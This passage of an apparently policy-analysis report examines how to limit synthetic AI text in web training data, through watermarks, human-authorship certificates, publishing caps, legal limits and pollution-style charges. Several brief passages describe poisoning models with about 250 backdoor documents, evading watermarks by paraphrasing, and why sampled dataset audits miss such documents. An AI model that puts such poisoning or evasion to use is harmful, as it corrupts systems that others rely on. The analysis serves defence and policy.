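More companies have made promises since then, and the European Commission now lists 95 signatories to the part of the code for AI providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, two large Chinese developers of open-weight models, are not on the list. Signing only commits a company to act, and the signatories are at different stages of doing so. In a passage quoted by the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), Anthropic promised to watermark text from Claude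 models launched in the EU from 2 August. It plans to add the mark to older models. OpenAI's watermarks covered mainly images and audio in August, according to Axios.

A good test of compliance would be to collect text from each popular chatbot, check it with the company's own detector, and repeat the check after ordinary editing and publication. The share of marks that survive publication matters more for training than the share of chatbots that add them, and the two could be very different. InfoQ reports that programmers began publishing tools to counter the marks within hours of the marks' introduction.

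### Whether a mark survives a crawl

The laws were written mainly to help readers. The Commission says marking is meant to help people tell AI content from other content. Its guidelines list researchers, the media, search engines and copyright holders among those who benefit, but do not mention developers who train models. Whether a mark helps a developer depends on what happens to it as the content moves from the web page into the training dataset.

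A visible label in a page's footer would disappear when a developer extracts the main text. The EU's official label is an icon, so a text dataset would lose it too unless the page also had a written notice. The crawl still contains the page's original code, so a developer could easily fix this by looking for the label there before extracting the text. A standard tag for AI content would make the search simpler.

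Signed metadata is more likely to work for images, because a developer who downloads the original file can check its signature. The signature must be checked before any resizing, because resizing breaks the link between the metadata and the image. Signed metadata can't help if the website has already removed it.

A text watermark should survive extraction well because it is in the words themselves, but it is hard to detect. Each company's watermark may need its own key or detector, and there is no way to tell from a page which one to try. A service that checked 1,000 pages a second would take 24 days to check the 2.1 billion pages of the June 2026 crawl for one watermark, and eight months to check them for ten incompatible ones.

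Checking for watermarks should become somewhat easier. Companies that sign the code must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, for example through a shared detector or a public signpost to the right one. Fewer watermarking systems would also help, and *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) mentions partnerships with Apple, NVIDIA, OpenAI and others. Anthropic plans to offer detection as an online service, according to Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* (2026). An online service suits a reader checking one article, but a developer with billions of pages would rather run detection software on its own computers, and might not want to send its training data to a competitor.

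Giving everyone detection software lets people remove a mark by changing a few words, testing the result and repeating until the detector finds nothing. If the software reveals the key, people can also forge the mark. A publisher could then add it to human-written text, and developers who filter out marked pages would discard that text.

Even partial marking could help a great deal with ordinary synthetic text. Suppose 23.6 percent of a crawl is synthetic and a developer finds and removes 60 percent of those pages. The synthetic share of the remaining pages is

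(0.236 × 0.4) / (0.764 + 0.236 × 0.4) ≈ 0.11

or 11 percent. In the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, the permanent error depends on the square of the share, so it would fall by about 78 percent. This assumes that the unmarked pages are no worse than the marked ones. They may well be worse, since a publisher who removes marks probably cares less about quality.

Removing every marked page might also be a mistake, since Kang and colleagues found that some rephrased text helps training. A developer could use the marks to control the share of synthetic text in its training data, and other filters to choose the better pages. In theory, marks would also be useful because some of the permanent errors that Amin and colleagues studied arise when a learner can't tell real data from synthetic data.

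None of this helps with the synthetic pages that publishers produced between late 2022 and the summer of 2026. Most of them have no watermark, so developers will have to rely on statistical detectors to find them.

### Origin is not truth

A label or watermark shows how someone made a page, not whether the page is accurate. A person can invent a news story without AI, and developers who treated unmarked text as trustworthy would make that story more influential.

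Someone who wants to poison a model has good reason to avoid labels and watermarks. They can write the documents by hand, use an open-weight model without a watermark, or paraphrase a chatbot's output. A backdoor may need only 250 documents, and one person could rewrite that many in a few weeks. A filter that removed 60 percent of synthetic pages might remove none of the poisoned documents.

Authorities can punish people who break labelling rules only if they can find them, and investigators cannot trace a missing label.

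The guidelines for Article 50 also exclude output meant only for machines and never seen by a person. Someone who served generated pages only to crawlers might argue that the marking duty did not apply, even though those pages would go straight into training data.

Labels may also change less for readers than lawmakers hope. According to ComplexDiscovery, the US law professors Silbey and Hartzog argue that disclosure rules don't fully account for how much the volume of AI content affects what people can find. Factories that reported to the Toxics Release Inventory risked bad publicity and a lower share price, but a small site that earns money from one-off visits has little reputation to lose. Labels would put more pressure on such a site if search engines ranked labelled pages lower, but honest publishers would then have a reason to stop labelling.

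### Certifying human work instead

Dolezal and colleagues doubt that watermark rules will be enough, because people can easily get around them. They suggest verifying human work instead, using signed records similar to C2PA's, and having search engines favour the verified work. Publishers may want to hide an AI label, but human writers would want a certificate that brought them more readers or a higher price for their data. Open-weight models would also be less of a problem, since their text would have no certificate.

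The main difficulty is deciding what to certify. A camera can sign a photograph when it takes it, which is reasonable evidence that a sensor recorded the image, although someone could point the camera at a screen. Writing has no similar moment of capture, so a digital signature can prove only that a particular person approved an article, which they may have pasted from a chatbot. The Authors Guild, a US writers' organisation, offers a "Human Authored" mark for books that depends largely on the author's word.

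Stronger proof of human authorship requires more surveillance. Writing software could record each keystroke and revision, but this would expose abandoned drafts and working habits, and someone could still retype a chatbot's answer. A scheme that checks identity documents or scans faces or irises could limit each person to one account, but it would also create a record that a government or a thief might use to identify anonymous writers.

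Marking content as AI-generated mostly avoids the need to identify its creator. Under the Commission's guidelines, marking concerns how content was made, and companies should not process information about its creator for this purpose. Certifying that a human made something is harder to do without identifying that person. Cryptographers have designed credentials that let people prove they are on a list of verified people without revealing which one they are. But someone still has to check each person before they join the list, and a member can rent out a credential to a content farm.

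Certificates would also be easier to get for people with the right equipment, documents and time. A Montenegrin blogger might never apply for one, and a developer who trained only on certified pages would lose text that is already scarce. Developers would do better to treat a certificate as one reason to keep a page than to delete pages without one.

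## Limits on how much may be published or used

A quantity limit would restrict how much machine-written text publishers may post, which labels do not do, just as a permit restricts how much waste a factory may pour into a river. US water law has used such limits for more than fifty years, and they have worked much better on pollution from pipes than on runoff from fields.

### Permits for pipes, targets for fields

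The Clean Water Act of 1972 made it illegal to discharge a pollutant from a point source into protected waters without a permit. A permit limits how much of each pollutant a factory or sewage plant may release, and the holder must measure its discharge and report the results. The basic limits reflect what good treatment equipment can achieve. If the river would still be too dirty under those limits, the regulator sets stricter ones.

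Most farm run-off falls outside this system. The Act defines a point source as a distinct channel, such as a pipe or ditch, and excludes rainwater running off farmland and water draining back from irrigated fields. Large feedlots do count as point sources, including dairies that confine 700 or more cows.

For waters that remain polluted despite the permits, states must work out a total maximum daily load (TMDL). This is the most of a pollutant that the water can receive in a day and still meet its quality standard. The EPA divides it into three parts:

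TMDL = ΣWLA + ΣLA + MOS

ΣWLA is the sum of the allocations to point sources, and ΣLA is the sum of the allocations to diffuse sources and natural background. MOS is a margin of safety, which allows for errors in predicting how the water will respond.

Suppose the town's river can take 1,000 kilograms of nitrogen a day. The state allocates 250 to the paper mill and 650 to the farms, and keeps 100 as a margin. It writes the mill's 250 into a permit, but the farms' 650 is only a target. If the farms release 1,100 kilograms a day, the river will fail its standard even if the mill closes.

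The farms' figure may also be little more than a guess. The federal rules, reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Definitions*, allow allocations for diffuse sources to range from reasonably accurate estimates to "gross allotments". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Clean Water Act and Pollutant Total Maximum Daily Loads (TMDLs)*, the programme for setting these limits lay dormant until lawsuits forced states and the EPA to act.

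The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed state officials about 191 TMDLs that were more than five years old. According to GAO's *Clean Water Act* (2013), the officials reported that 83 percent of TMDLs had met their targets for point sources and 20 percent had met those for diffuse sources. At least two-thirds lacked enough money and enough participation by landowners, and the EPA has no direct power to make landowners act. The Water Environment Federation's *GAO Report Recommends Clean Water Act Regulate Farm Discharges* (2014) recounts GAO's estimate that repairing the damage from diffuse pollution would take more than 1,000 years at past rates of funding and restoration. GAO suggested that Congress reconsider the voluntary approach, but Congress did not act.

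The survey recorded officials' opinions, but later evidence on water quality is no more encouraging. There are now more than 75,000 TMDLs, and *Dirty Water* (Brett 2025) estimated that fewer than 1 percent of the waters they cover had improved significantly. The estimate is approximate because it extrapolates from samples of waters that states had taken off their lists of polluted waters. Brett names Chesapeake Bay as one of the successes, but much of the reduction there came from upgrades to sewage plants, which need permits.

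A national target for the synthetic share of the web would have the same weakness as the farms' 650 kilograms. It would need to restrict specific parties, and the candidates are model providers, publishers, platforms and the developers who train on the pages.

### Model providers and publishers

A cap on model providers' output would be the easiest to measure. But providers cannot tell which words their customers will publish, so the cap would restrict private emails and computer code as much as web pages. Publishers could also avoid it by switching to open-weight models.

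A cap on how much each website may publish would miss most of the growth in AI text. A large newspaper can publish more than 100 articles a day, so the cap would have to be around 3,000 a month to avoid restricting it. Most of the growth comes from small sites, which typically have far fewer pages than that, so almost none of them would reach the cap.

A lower cap would restrict the larger content farms if they could not get round it by registering more domains. The network of 18 sites that He and Govindan found carries about 290,000 posts. With a limit of 100 new posts per domain per month, the owner would need more than 13 years to publish that many. With about 240 domains, it would take one year, and the extra domains would cost a little over $2,000 at roughly $10 each.

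A regulator could avoid this by counting posts per owner, and could require permits only above a certain size, as the Clean Water Act does for feedlots. Shared advertising accounts would help identify some owners. Such a rule would apply only to the few publishers who resemble point sources.

### arXiv's cap of two papers a month

Platforms can count what each account uploads, and some already limit it. The best-documented cap is at arXiv, a free online archive where scientists post papers, often before peer review. Volunteers check each submission for basic standards. Monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a limit that would apply to all submitters from 1 October and called it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

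arXiv now limits each person to two submissions per calendar month and three papers under consideration at once (Gault, 2026). Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a relatively small proportion of authors were submitting many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. arXiv had already tried narrower measures. It stopped accepting most review articles and position papers in computer science, required new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and threatened one-year bans for people who submitted AI slop.

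In October 2026, the first month of the cap, arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4 percent more than in September, which makes the cap look like a failure.

One month is too little to judge the cap by, partly because October is usually busier than September. In 2024, submissions rose roughly 17 percent, from 20,569 in September to about 24,000 in October. The smaller rise of 4.4 percent might mean that the cap held submissions down, or that autumn was slower for unrelated reasons. Comparing two pairs of months cannot distinguish these explanations.

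The total number of submissions is also a poor measure of whether the cap achieved its purpose. Suppose 500 people had each submitted six papers in September. Limiting them to two each would remove 2,000 papers, about 5 percent of the total, but a few thousand extra papers from other people would hide the effect. The moderators' work might still be much easier that month. A better test would track submissions per person, rejection rates and waiting times over several months and compare them with those of a similar archive without a cap.

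Authors can also get round the rule, because the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns submitting. Avasthi (2026) objects to the cap itself, because it ties the amount of science that enters the record to the time moderators have. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. A scientist whose AI tools produce three good papers a month has to hold one back, while someone who writes two bad ones can submit both.

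SocArXiv, a separate archive for the social sciences, restricted submissions by subject instead. For about three months from November 2025, it turned away most papers about AI. Its director, Cohen (2026), explains that this was to relieve moderators and allow time to write a new policy. Moderators can apply such a rule quickly, but it excludes careful papers on the banned subject and doesn't filter out careless papers on other subjects.

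These caps protect people's time more than they protect training data. The June 2026 crawl found about 11,000 new web addresses for every paper submitted to arXiv in its record month.

### Booksellers and search engines

In September 2023, Amazon limited self-publishers on its Kindle service to three new titles a day. That still allows 1,095 books a year, and Amazon expected the limit to affect very few of them. The limit stops someone from uploading thousands of books in an afternoon but does little to stop a patient person with several accounts. Amazon also requires publishers to tell it, but not readers, when a book contains AI-generated text.

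Search engines can make publishing less profitable, but they cannot prevent it. Since March 2024, Google's spam policy has prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. The policy sets no specific number of pages and applies whether people or machines wrote them. Google later said that this and related changes had cut low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 percent. That figure is Google's own and covers only search results, so the pages may still be online for crawlers to collect.

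Other platforms restrict AI work without setting a numerical limit. ComplexDiscovery reports that the music site Bandcamp bars music made wholly or largely by AI, and that Spotify, by default, does not recommend artists who may not be real people. Demotion works against publishers who want visitors, as most owners of machine-written sites do, but it has no effect on someone who wants only crawlers to read the page.

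### China's 5 percent threshold

A limit can also apply when developers collect data. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published TC260-003, a set of security requirements for AI services open to the public. Under these requirements, a developer should check a source before collecting text from it, and should not use the source if more than 5 percent of its content is illegal or harmful. The developer should check again after collecting. The document is not a law, but companies use it to show regulators that a service is ready for release. A national standard that builds on it, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect in November 2025.

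"Illegal or harmful" refers to 20 categories in China's rules for online content, including material that undermines state power, rumours that disturb public order, and exaggerated headlines that don't match the article. Machine-written text is not one of them, so the threshold doesn't limit synthetic content as such. But it does show how a government can regulate the data developers train on without having to find the publishers.

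The result depends on what counts as a source. A site with a million pages, all of them harmful, fails the test if the developer checks it separately. The same site makes up only 0.05 percent of a crawl of 2.1 billion pages, so a developer who treated the whole crawl as one source could pass the test and keep every page.

The 2024 document also describes a test of the finished dataset. People read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable. A sample of that size gives a good estimate of the harmful share. If 4 percent of a large dataset is harmful, between 3.4 and 4.6 percent of the sample will be harmful about 19 times out of 20.

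The same sample is nearly useless against a backdoor. If 250 of 2.1 billion documents are poisoned, the chance that 4,000 random ones include even one of them is

4,000 × 250 / 2,100,000,000 ≈ 0.0005

or about one in 2,100. The reader who came across that one would also have to notice something wrong with it. Since a backdoor depends on the number of planted documents and not on their share, a dataset could pass the test easily and still contain all 250.

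### Choosing a level for synthetic text

A limit on share makes more sense for ordinary synthetic text, because the harm from repeated training depends largely on what share of the data is synthetic. Such a limit is hard to set because nobody knows at what share the harm becomes serious.

The right limit also depends on the kind of text. A 5 percent limit would have ruled out the mixtures with rephrased web text that worked best for Kang and colleagues, while a 30 percent limit would have allowed far more textbook-style text than was best in their small training runs.

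A TMDL accounts for uncertainty with a margin of safety, but for the web as a whole that margin would have to be very wide. One set of estimates by Visokay and colleagues ranges from 9 to 22 percent, so a regulator who set a 15 percent limit could not tell whether the web was above or below it. The regulator could instead set a charge without choosing a permitted total, but would still have to measure something.

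A developer can choose its own mixture of human and synthetic text more easily than a regulator can, because it can train small models on several mixtures and keep the best one. It also gains from choosing well. An official limit would therefore be most useful where the developer doesn't bear the harm, such as when models lose facts that few customers ask about. To prevent that loss, requiring a minimum amount of human text on neglected subjects might work better than capping the share of synthetic text.

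### What would count towards the limit

A water permit limits a named substance, such as nitrogen, that a laboratory can measure. "Synthetic content" is harder to measure, and it includes useful pages as well as harmful ones. Many people would rather limit "slop", meaning careless AI content that nobody asked for, but that term is hard to turn into a rule.

The law professors Silbey and Hartzog attempt to define slop in *AI Slop*, a September 2026 draft quoted in Solove's *What's AI Slop?* (2026). They describe it as the output of a generative AI system that someone produces "with little exertion", that "asymmetrically burdens recipients" and that "tends to degrade cultural domains". In other words, the sender made little effort, the reader has to do the work the sender skipped, and such material gradually damages the field it enters, whether science, art or office work. Each part is a matter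 of degree, so an item can fit the definition more or less closely.

Quality is deliberately not part of the test. ComplexDiscovery explains that a polished report may be slop if nobody vouches for it, and that a clumsy first draft is not necessarily slop. Automatic earthquake alerts take almost no human effort and leave readers to deal with any mistakes, but they pass the test because they improve what people know about earthquakes.

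In *The unwritten and the unread*, Sag doubts that the definition of slop helps anyone decide a new case. If slop differs from useful automation because it damages the field, a person has to know whether a use is harmful before applying the test. The damage is also cumulative, and one author can't easily judge what thousands of similar articles will do. A regulator deciding whether a plumber's guide to frozen pipes counts towards a limit would face both problems.

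Readers also disagree about individual cases. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), expert writers marked up news articles and answers to questions, and their yes-or-no judgements of slop varied from person to person. More specific labels for a text's faults helped to explain the differences. Some scholars reject the comparison with pollution altogether. In *Why Slop Matters* (2026), Kommers, Duede and colleagues argue that slop meets a real demand, because people collectively want more content than humans can supply.

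A rule based on AI detectors would be simpler but would exclude some good work. ComplexDiscovery reports that editors at the management journal *Organization Science* ran the abstracts of submitted papers through the Pangram detector. They rejected 69.6 percent of the papers scoring 70 percent or more without sending them to reviewers, compared with 43.7 percent of those scoring 15 percent or less. Heavy AI use was therefore a sign of weaker papers, but a ban on high scores would also have removed the three in ten high-scoring papers that the editors thought worth reviewing.

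None of these definitions was written with training data in mind. Rephrased web pages take a person almost no effort to produce and can still improve a model trained on them. A false page carefully written by hand is not slop, because no AI produced it, but it may be part of a backdoor attack. A limit on slop might make the web more pleasant to read without improving later models much.

### Free speech

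In the United States, the First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, so arXiv and Amazon may set whatever caps they like. But a law forcing platforms to set caps could be challenged. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a platform's choices about which posts to include in a feed are generally its own protected expression.

A legal limit on how much people may publish would be even harder to defend. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending, partly because they reduced the quantity of political speech. Requiring a permit to publish would resemble a prior restraint, which US courts presume to be unconstitutional. False statements have some protection too. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, although governments can still punish fraud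 and false advertising.

These obstacles would be smaller if AI-written text were not protected speech, as Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He reasons that protected speech needs a speaker who has rights and is communicating something. An AI model has no constitutional rights. Its developer built it to produce almost any message, so a particular answer does not express the developer's views. A user who asks a question is not the author of the answer. Salib accepts that readers have an interest in receiving the text, but thinks this justifies only weaker protection.

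Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson take the opposite view in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), arguing that the First Amendment protects what people want to read and the tools they use to express themselves, even if the machine has no rights of its own. *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965) offers some support for this. In that case, the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by post from abroad, without asking whether the senders had any rights.

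US courts have not settled whether a chatbot's output is speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that it was.

Salib's argument is most convincing for an answer in a private chat. It is weaker for text on the web, which a person has usually chosen to post, because people can adopt words they did not write, as a politician does with a speechwriter's draft. It is stronger when a program generates and posts thousands of pages that nobody reads first. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* proposes a similar test, in which courts would first ask whether any human expression is present. A content farm could probably pass this test by having someone choose the topics and edit a few lines.

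Courts would apply a more lenient test to a limit that covered all publishers regardless of what they wrote. The government would have to show that the limit served an important interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The evidence on training is weak support for such a limit, because nobody knows what share of synthetic text in the training data would harm a model, and some synthetic text helps. Developers can also filter the pages themselves, which restricts no one's speech.

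European human rights law gives governments more room to limit publishing. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information, but allows restrictions that are set out in law and "necessary in a democratic society" for one of several listed purposes, such as preventing crime or protecting health or the rights of others. The quality of training data is not a listed purpose, so a government would have to justify a limit by one that is, for example by arguing that it protects health from dangerous medical advice. Article 10 also lets states license broadcasters and cinemas, but doesn't mention websites.

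The European Court of Human Rights also asks whether a restriction is proportionate, and it has traditionally given governments more freedom to regulate commercial speech than political speech. A cap on networks of machine-written advertising sites would therefore be more likely to survive a legal challenge than one that included personal blogs.

Limiting what developers may train on interferes least with publishing, because every page can stay online. A US developer might still object that choosing training data is an editorial decision, and could cite *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), in which the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on using pharmacy records for marketing. The Chinese categories are a reason to take that objection seriously, since a government that decides which sources are too harmful to train on can also keep its critics' views out of AI systems' answers.

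## Charges on synthetic content and on measured pollution

A charge on synthetic text, unlike a cap, lets people publish as much as they are willing to pay for, so they stop posting pages that are worth less to them than the charge. Environmental economists have worked out how to set such a charge for pollution from a factory pipe, and have proposed a more unusual version for fields whose run-off nobody can measure.

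### A tax equal to the harm

The economist Arthur Pigou argued in 1920 that governments could correct some market failures by taxing activities that harm other people. A Pigouvian charge equals the harm done by one more unit of pollution. Suppose each tonne of the paper mill's waste costs the town $40 in extra water treatment. If the mill has to pay $40 a tonne, it will prevent every tonne it can for less than $40 and pay the charge on the rest. If a second mill can cut its waste more cheaply, it will cut more. The regulator doesn't need to know either mill's costs or decide how much each should cut.

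The regulator needs to know how much harm each unit does and how many units each mill releases. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the harm is often hard to estimate. Taxing a poor proxy for the harmful activity leaves some of the harm untaxed and penalises people who caused none.

Suppose that synthetic text costs AI developers $1 billion in total, a made-up figure, and that 23.6 percent of a crawl of 2.1 billion pages is synthetic. Suppose also that the cost rises with the square of that share, as in the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues. The average synthetic page then causes about $2 of harm, but one additional page causes about $3 because harm grows faster than the number of pages. With a charge of $3 a page, the network of 18 content sites described earlier would owe almost $900,000 for its 290,000 posts. Billing a plumber for one AI-written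 guide would cost more than the $3 owed.

A detector's mistakes would weaken the charge. Write h for the harm and, as before, Se for the detector's sensitivity and Sp for its specificity. To make a synthetic page cost its publisher h more than a human one on average, the charge on each flagged page must be

t = h / (Se + Sp − 1)

With h at $3, Se at 0.72 and Sp at 0.99, the charge rises to about $4.20. Publishers would also pay it on one in every hundred human-written pages. The formula also assumes that publishers do nothing to avoid detection, but a charge of this size would give them a reason to reword each page until the detector missed it.

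### Charging everyone for the same reading

Karp notes that the ordinary Pigouvian tax does not work when a regulator cannot measure each firm's pollution. Segerson proposed charging every suspected polluter according to the ambient quality of the water in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (1985), and published a journal article on the scheme in 1988. Economists now call this kind of charge an ambient tax.

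Suppose three publishers post synthetic pages to an archive that developers train on. Each unit of 1,000 pages does $30 of harm. At first each publisher posts 40 units, for a total of 120. Avoiding a unit costs a publisher money, such as lost advertising revenue or a writer's wages, and each further unit costs more to avoid. The regulator can measure the total in the archive but can't tell which publisher posted which pages.

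Segerson's scheme charges each publisher the full $30 of damage for every unit of pollution above a target for the total. If the regulator instead divided the bill for the damage equally, each publisher would save only $10 by adding one unit less.

| Publisher | Cost of avoiding the nth unit | Units avoided if each pays $10 | Units avoided if each pays $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 × n | 10 | 30 |
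| B | $2 × n | 5 | 15 |
| C | $3 × n | 3 | 10 |
| Total | | 18 | 55 |

With the full charge, each publisher avoids every unit of pollution whose harm would exceed the cost of avoiding it. Total pollution falls to 65 units. If the target is also 65, nobody pays anything.

Now suppose C ignores the scheme and keeps posting 40 units. The total is 75, ten above the target, so each publisher owes $300. Together they pay $900 for $300 of damage. A and B are charged even though they have done their share, but neither gains by posting more, because each extra unit would add $30 to its own bill.

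Each of the three publishers must pay for the full marginal damage, so total payments rise by three times that amount. Segerson saw no reason why payments to a regulator should equal the damage, and dropping that requirement prevents free-riding.

Rain and other chance events also change the reading, so Segerson's formula deals in expected payments. If x is the measured pollution and x* the target, each polluter pays

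T = t × (x − x*) + k when x is above x*

T = t × (x − x*) when it is not

When pollution is below the target, the charge T is negative and the polluter receives money. The fixed penalty k can create the same incentive as the rate t. If avoiding one more unit of pollution makes the group 2 percentage points more likely to meet its target, a penalty of $1,500 gives the polluter an expected saving of $30 for avoiding that unit. A rate of $15 with a penalty of $750 gives the same incentive as a rate of $30 alone, and halves the subsidies the government pays when pollution is below the target.

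The scheme lets farmers choose how to cut pollution, and no inspector has to visit their fields. But according to Segerson, setting it up requires estimates of the damage, the polluters' costs, and how each polluter's efforts change the measured pollution level. That last estimate would require a model of each watershed.

### Laboratory groups and Everglades farms

Most evidence on ambient taxes comes from laboratory experiments in which paid participants act as polluting firms. In *Experimental Evidence on Policy Approaches That Link Agricultural Subsidies to Water Quality*, Palm-Forster, Suter and Messer had participants choose how intensively to farm and whether to buy a cleaner technology. One treatment used an ambient tax, and another took away part or all of each farmer's subsidy when the group's pollution exceeded a target. Both treatments brought pollution close to the level that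 was best for the group and its downstream neighbours combined.

Unlike a tax, the threat of losing a subsidy stops deterring farmers once pollution is so high that the whole subsidy is gone, because they lose nothing more by polluting further. Participants mostly kept pollution below that level. In another treatment, farmers who bought the cleaner technology kept their subsidy whatever the others did. This seems fairer, and more participants bought the technology, but pollution fell no further. The cuts also cost more, because some participants could have reduced pollution more cheaply by farming less intensively.

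Nearly all the earlier experiments that Palm-Forster and colleagues review found that groups can meet a target under a well-designed scheme, even when individuals don't behave as the theory predicts. The details affect how efficiently they do so. Spraggon (2002), in *Exogenous targeting instruments as a solution to group moral hazards*, tested four of Segerson's schemes. When Spraggon gave participants less information in another experiment, the groups' totals did not change significantly, but efficiency fell. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, found that changing the threshold at which the tax begins left average emissions the same but made differences between individual decisions more wasteful. *Ambient-Based Pollution Mechanisms* reports that the mix of large and small firms significantly changed what groups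 did, although theory predicts that it should not matter.

Few governments have tried to penalise polluters this way. Palm-Forster and colleagues attribute this mainly to politics, since a farmer who spends heavily on cleaner methods can still be fined because of the neighbours' pollution or the weather. *Nonpoint Pollution Control* (2003) explores a gentler use of the tax, as a threat the regulator holds in reserve.

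The best-known levy on diffuse farm pollution is in Florida, where phosphorus from sugar and vegetable farms drains towards the Everglades. *The polluter pays principle and Everglades restoration* calls it a unique example of making polluters pay for this kind of run-off. The levy is $25 an acre from November 2014 to November 2026 and lower afterwards, according to a Florida Senate bill analysis. Florida Farm Bureau's *EAA Farmers Exceed Phosphorus Reduction Goals* (2026) puts the area covered by the programme at about 474,000 acres, so the $25 rate would raise almost $12 million a year.

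The law also requires growers to cut the area's phosphorus by 25 percent. *Everglades Ag Area Growers Focus on Water Quality*, an article in the trade publication Growing Produce, reports an average cut of 57 percent. Little of that cut can be a direct effect of the flat levy, because a farmer who halves the run-off from an acre still owes $25 for that acre. Until 2013 the law was closer to Segerson's idea, with higher rates but credits for growers when the area as a whole beat its target. Growers had to adopt cleaner practices even then, so the results do not isolate the effect of the money.

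Florida could collect the levy because it had a list of the farms and their acreage.

### Thirty-three million publishers

No such list exists for the web, and the total charge under Segerson's scheme becomes absurd when the group is so large. Suppose each of the 33.6 million domains in the June 2026 crawl has a different owner, the charge is $3 a page, and the crawl holds one million more synthetic pages than the target. Each owner would owe $3 million. Together they would owe about $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output, for pages that did about $3 million of harm.

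If the crawl contained a million fewer synthetic pages than the target, governments would owe the publishers the same amount. But a million pages is only 0.05 percent of the crawl, far less than the uncertainty in estimates of the synthetic share, so governments could not be sure whether they owed the publishers or the publishers owed them.

Dividing the charge among the publishers would make it affordable, but it would give them almost no incentive to withhold pages, because each would save less than a ten-millionth of a dollar per page withheld. A fixed penalty for missing a target would be no more effective, because one small site has almost no effect on whether the web meets it.

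Many of these publishers are also anonymous or live in countries that would not collect the charge. A farmer can escape the scheme only by giving up farming, as Segerson noted, but a website owner can let a $10 domain lapse and register another.

### Charging the model providers

The few companies behind the most popular chatbots are a more plausible group to charge. If five providers each paid $3 for every synthetic page above the target, an excess of one million pages would cost each of them $3 million. They could respond by raising prices for customers who generate articles in bulk, closing the accounts of known content farms, or making their models' text less repetitive.

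The bill would still depend heavily on measurement. In a 2.1-billion-page crawl, an error of one percentage point in the measured synthetic share would miscount 21 million pages and change each company's bill by $63 million. The measured share would also include text from open-weight models that people run privately. The five companies would pay five times the damage from this text, although they could do nothing about it.

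Watermarks might remove the need for a group charge. If each company's text carried its own mark, a regulator could sample the web, count the pages with each mark, and charge each company for its share. Diffuse pollution could then be measured more like discharge from a pipe. But each company would design its own watermark, and a weaker one would lower its charge. To detect weakening, the regulator would have to regularly buy text from each chatbot, publish it, and check how much of it the detectors could still find. The count would still miss text from which customers had removed the marks.

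### Two models of polluted information

Economists have also modelled charges on information directly. In the model of Zhang and Zhang, introduced earlier, a platform decides how strictly to moderate content and what to promote. Producers then choose between good and poor content, and consumers decide whether to spend effort checking what they read. The market settles into what they call a polluted information equilibrium. Producers ignore the harm their poor content causes, and the platform promotes some of it because it attracts attention. Consumers check too little because much of the benefit of checking goes to other people.

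Zhang and Zhang propose a remedy for each fault:

- a tax on poor content equal to the direct harm plus the damage to public trust
- provenance standards, which make good content easier to recognise
- a legal duty on platforms to give some weight to social welfare as well as profit.

They prove that this combination can produce the best possible outcome if technology stands still and the government has complete information. Since neither is true, they suggest adjusting the tax with an Information Pollution Index. The index combines the share of attention that goes to poor content, the loss of welfare, the decline of trust, and how far text generators have outrun detectors. If I is the index and I* its target, the tax changes in each period by

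η × (I − I*) / I*

where η sets the speed of adjustment. With an index of 0.694, a target of 0.6 and η at $1, the tax would rise by about 16 cents.

Zhang and Zhang's tax resembles Segerson's scheme in that both depend on a measurement of overall pollution, but Zhang and Zhang use that measurement only to set the rate. Each producer's bill still depends on how much poor content that producer made, so the tax requires the individual measurements that Segerson's scheme avoids.

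Their numerical results come from a simulation with 100 producers and 300 consumers, not from market data. The combined policy raised welfare by 2.3 percent, more than any single measure, but it barely reduced the share of pollution, from 0.774 without any policy to 0.753. The simulation represented the proposed tax by letting the platform keep more of the producers' revenue, which penalises good content as well as poor, so it didn't test the tax itself. The index tended to rise as welfare fell, with a correlation of −0.839, but loss of welfare is one of the index's four parts, so some of that correlation is built in.

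The same two researchers wrote *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (January 2026), which treats the volume of synthetic content as congestion. Every reader loses

β × ln(1 + ηD)

where D is the volume of AI content, β is how much readers mind the clutter, and η here is a scaling factor. The best tax on one more unit is the rate at which this loss grows:

βη / (1 + ηD)

With β at 2 and η at 1, the tax is 1 when D is 1 and 0.5 when D is 3. It falls as the web fills up because another item makes little difference to a reader who already has too much to read. In the formula of Dohmatob and colleagues, however, each additional page does more harm to training as the synthetic share rises. A government that wanted to protect readers and models would therefore have reasons both to raise the rate and to lower it.

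This model's results also come from a simulation, with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. As AI content spreads, welfare keeps rising if consumers are fairly tolerant of clutter, but rises and then falls if they are less tolerant. The researchers chose their main value of β to produce that rise and fall, so the simulation illustrates how too much AI content could reduce welfare but is not evidence that it does.

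### What to tax

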